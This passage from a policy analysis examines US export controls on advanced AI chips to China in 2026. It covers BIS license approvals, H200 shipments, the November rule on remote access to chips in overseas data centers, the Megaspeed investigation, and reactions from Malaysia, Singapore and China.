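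The 25 percent tariff is better protected in court than the 15 percent deal because, on its face, it is a duty on imports, not a tax on exports or a fee for a license. An opponent could still argue that a chip brought in only to be shipped out again is effectively an export. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo because the charge depended on the cargo's value and not on the services the exporter used, and the 25 percent tariff also depends on value. The tariff's legal basis is also questionable. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and it is difficult to see how a chip threatens national security by stopping at an American laboratory on its way to China. As with the 15 percent deal, though, the company that pays is the one that wants the license, so it may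 be reluctant to sue.

### Licenses for 879,868 chips

For most of 2026 the public knew little about how BIS was using its new discretion. On November 19 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published license records under a power in the Export Control Reform Act. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

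Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 of the 879,868 chips and Alibaba for 75,000, together about a quarter of the total. Baidu and the carmaker BYD were also approved buyers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026, so the earliest came before BIS changed its review policy.

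If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be 13.9 billion, more than 17 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year quota of ordinary licenses for a middle-tier country such as India. BIS approved these chips for China, the main target of the controls. The actual total depends on the mix of Nvidia and AMD chips.

All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses. The approvals can be lawful because the list does not itself ban exports, and its definition is broader than that of the "military end user" that exporters must rule out under the January rule. They are still awkward for an administration whose Defense Department says these companies help China's military.

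The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to make some of its sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If so, "case-by-case" review leaned toward approval in practice. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, which suggests otherwise, but some of the remaining applications may have been pending when the records ended.

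### What reached China

The records list the entries as "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which had begun requiring its own permission for H200 imports.

Chinese officials let some H200s in over the summer. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside mainland China.

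That condition conflicts with the American one. Washington presumes it will deny a license when a Chinese company wants the chips outside China, and Beijing did not want most of them on the mainland. Hong Kong meets both conditions, since it is outside the mainland but counts as China under US export rules. This may help explain why about 600,000 H200s were waiting there in early November, a figure that AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributed to two people familiar with the matter.

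The estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for at most 120,000 chips at that price. Nvidia may not count a sale until the buyer can import the chips, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile. The sales figure is more reliable than the stockpile estimate.

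Nvidia announced the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales on a November 17 call. If the customs value matched the sale price, those sales would have brought the government about $600 million in tariffs. Nvidia said on the same call that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. US licensing policy for the H200 had not changed.

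Meanwhile, Chinese companies were buying weaker chips in much larger numbers. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Sales of chips just weak enough to be allowed under the Biden rules were on course to far exceed sales of the stronger chips that Trump allowed.

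### The case for selling and the case against

The administration argues that if American companies leave the Chinese market, Huawei will take it and use the revenue to build chips that compete with Nvidia's worldwide. It also argues that sales would keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and pay for American research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called giving up the market "a disservice to our country".

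How much this matters depends on how many chips Huawei can make. In June 2025, Kessler estimated that it could make at most 200,000 that year. By December, White House officials thought Huawei could make a few million of its leading AI chip in 2026, Bloomberg reported, which made the H200 look like a smaller concession. That same month, Chris McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would provide only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Computing power is a better measure here than the number of chips, because a Huawei chip does much less than one of Nvidia's latest.

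Critics argue that, because of the same shortage, each H200 gives China computing power it could not otherwise get, and that some of this power will serve its military. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that without exports the United States would add more than 20 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026, and that large H200 sales could cut the ratio to single digits.

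Prices in China support the critics' view of the shortage. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan there by the end of October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Buyers would not pay that if Huawei's chips were good substitutes. Beijing's conduct also weakens the administration's argument about dependence. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors. Under that plan, China would get American chips for training, where its own are weakest, and still reserve a large market for Huawei. The revenue argument is also weak so far, since Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales made up about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter. But the critics' larger estimates assumed more sales than Beijing allowed.

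Members of both parties in Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling to China. The Senate put it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in December. The supply condition in the January rule resembles the act's requirement, except that exporters certify their own compliance to an agency that wants the sales to go ahead. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the SAFE Chips Act four days before Trump's H200 announcement. It would bar BIS for 30 months from licensing chips more powerful than those China could already buy.

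Mast's bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would treat advanced chips like weapons by requiring the administration to notify Congress of a planned sale to China and giving Congress 30 days to block it. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Under such a law, Congress would have seen the Tencent and Alibaba licenses before BIS issued them, instead of at least six months later.

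## The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

The disputes over the H20 and the H200 were about chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy. Those companies could also rent American chips abroad, including the Blackwell chips that BIS would not license for China. The headquarters test did not prevent this, because it covered only companies that received the chips.

This gap came from BIS's own reading of the EAR. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that the EAR did not cover the supply of computing capacity through the cloud, and reaffirmed that view in 2014. The EAR apply to hardware, software and technical data that change hands or cross a border, whereas a chip rented through the cloud stays where it is and keeps the same owner.

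### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would mostly have collected information, and the administration never finalized it. Biden's later AI Diffusion Rule went further by capping chip purchases and restricting rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

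The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would change the statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips much as it regulates exports. BIS could then require a license from whoever rents out a chip, even if the chip has never left the United States. The bill's sponsor, New York Republican Michael Lawler, told Congress that controls on physical exports leave China "a real tool to sidestep" them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS acted on its own in November.

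### The Megaspeed investigation

BIS acted during an investigation of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting some of its chips to China, which the company denies.

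The Commerce and Justice departments described the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement reported by ABC News. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singaporean law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia.

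The case involves moving restricted chips to China without a license, which was already illegal but hard to catch. It also involves renting the same chips to Chinese companies from Malaysia, which was legal (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The new rule has a separate measure for each practice.

The investigation also divided the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual attribution for a BIS regulation.

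### When renting requires a license

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) A company needs a license to export controlled AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing power to Chinese companies. As in the headquarters test, this includes foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule treats companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries the same way. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

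Morrison Foerster give the threshold for "significant" as an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000. For the two chips that matter most, that works out as follows:

- **H200:** 12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each.
- **Blackwell processor in the GB300:** 12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 processors, fewer than it takes to fill three of Nvidia's 72-processor racks.

This is a low threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a middle-tier country import more than twice that amount every year without a license. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. The cluster's TPP was therefore about 32 million, also well above the threshold. Leading developers now use far larger clusters.

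An operator can't stay below the threshold just by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators. This would hamper training a single large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it would interfere much less with running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users.

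The control also applies after chips are delivered. If an operator bought chips for European customers and later switches them to a Chinese one, it needs a license once it crosses the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The main threat to these operators is therefore losing access to new chips, which is serious because they have to replace their hardware every few years.

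Applications get case-by-case review. The rule is therefore more lenient on renting than on owning, because a Chinese company that wants to buy the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. A reasonable argument for the difference is that an operator can cut off a tenant, and Washington can pressure the operator. But case-by-case review also makes the rule's effect depend on the officials who apply it. Under the same policy, BIS had approved sales of 150,000 chips to Tencent and its subsidiaries. If those were all H200s, they would be nearly 200 times the threshold for renting.

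BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it does not consider them the same security threat. Garekar gives TikTok's local operations as an example. The exemption spares ordinary businesses, but it is hard to enforce because the data center operator would have to know what its customer was using the chips for. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also develops AI models, and the chips that rank videos can also train them.

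The rule covers only exports and transfers abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent chips that stay in the United States. That will remain true unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act and BIS uses the power the act would give it to restrict such rentals.

### Licenses for five countries

The measure against smuggling applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters now need a license to send controlled AI chips to these countries or transfer the chips within them, no matter who the data center's customers are. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

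All five were in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule leaves most of that tier alone:

| Destination | AI Diffusion Rule as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Taiwan, United Kingdom | Generally no license for local companies | No license |
| India, Poland, Switzerland | License for all but small orders, with quotas | No license |
| Saudi Arabia | License for all but small orders, with quotas | License, under the 2023 requirement |
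| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | License for all but small orders, with quotas | License, except for US-headquartered buyers |

(The headquarters test and the control on renting apply in every row.)

The new list addresses the complaint that Biden's tiers insulted allies such as Poland. But Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion to support the list. The Megaspeed case makes it easy to see why BIS chose Singapore and Malaysia, but not why it chose Brazil.

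The exception for American buyers covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. Amazon can therefore equip a data center in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, American operators with a universal authorization could place at most 7 percent of their computing power in a country like Singapore. The new exception has no such cap, so it treats American cloud companies better than Biden's rule did. The control on renting still applies to them, so Amazon would need a license to provide a Chinese company with more than 12,000,000 TPP in Singapore.

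### Foundries and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS also tightened the foundry rule of January 2025, which requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. Chip designers in places where AI chips require a license now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. BIS wants to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. For example, a Chinese designer might order from TSMC through an overseas office. But the license requirement now also covers the five newly listed countries, so a startup in Singapore with no Chinese connection may find it harder to get an ordinary processor made.

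The same document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on the weights of closed AI models. BIS wrote that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. That is hard to reconcile with its July 2026 rule on the UAE, which relied on the worldwide requirement.

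The Trump administration kept two parts of Biden's rule. One is the exception that lets companies receive chips to develop, manufacture or store them. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which was the broadest claim of jurisdiction in Biden's rule. The new control on renting depends on that reach, because BIS needs it to control a chip that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Norway. The administration repealed the general license requirement that went with it.

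### A "logical extension" or a new control

BIS calls the control on renting "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a license to obtain these chips anywhere in the world, and renting gave them the same computing power. Morrison Foerster also counts the rule as part of a long trend of expansion, "albeit in fits and starts", since October 2022.

Wiley calls BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies "significant but contestable". If those projects were lawful, their operators only have to apply for a license now. If not, the operators could face penalties for chips they installed years ago. The 2009 and 2014 opinions favor the operators, since BIS had told the public that cloud computing was outside its rules. BIS has a better case where an operator was a front for a Chinese buyer, because the headquarters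 test already covered that. The phrase "logical extension" describes the policy fairly but understates the legal change, since Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for the cloud.

### Responses and enforcement

Companies mostly asked for clarity. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for guidance and support with the new licenses. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It also singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comments to BIS. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

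Singapore's government said that it was studying the rule and did not condone companies that used their association with the country to break other countries' laws. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Singapore's home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its chip investigations despite repeated requests.

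Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements, but said he had seen no evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted American conditions on American companies but rejected any that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His objection was about manufacturing, so Malaysia could still cooperate on the data centers that most concern Washington.

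China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The threat is credible because China answered the affiliates rule in 2025 with controls on rare earths.

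The control on renting will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments. A rental leaves no customs record, and a Chinese company can rent through a shell company whose owners are difficult to trace. BIS therefore relies on operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats may persuade a government to cooperate, but they don't give it the information it needs.

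Johari told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia cannot enforce the rules without knowing which companies import the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He has asked Washington for a list. The new rule should help BIS compile one, since license applications name the buyers, and exporters have to report what they ship to American companies, but Malaysian inspectors will benefit only if BIS shares the list.
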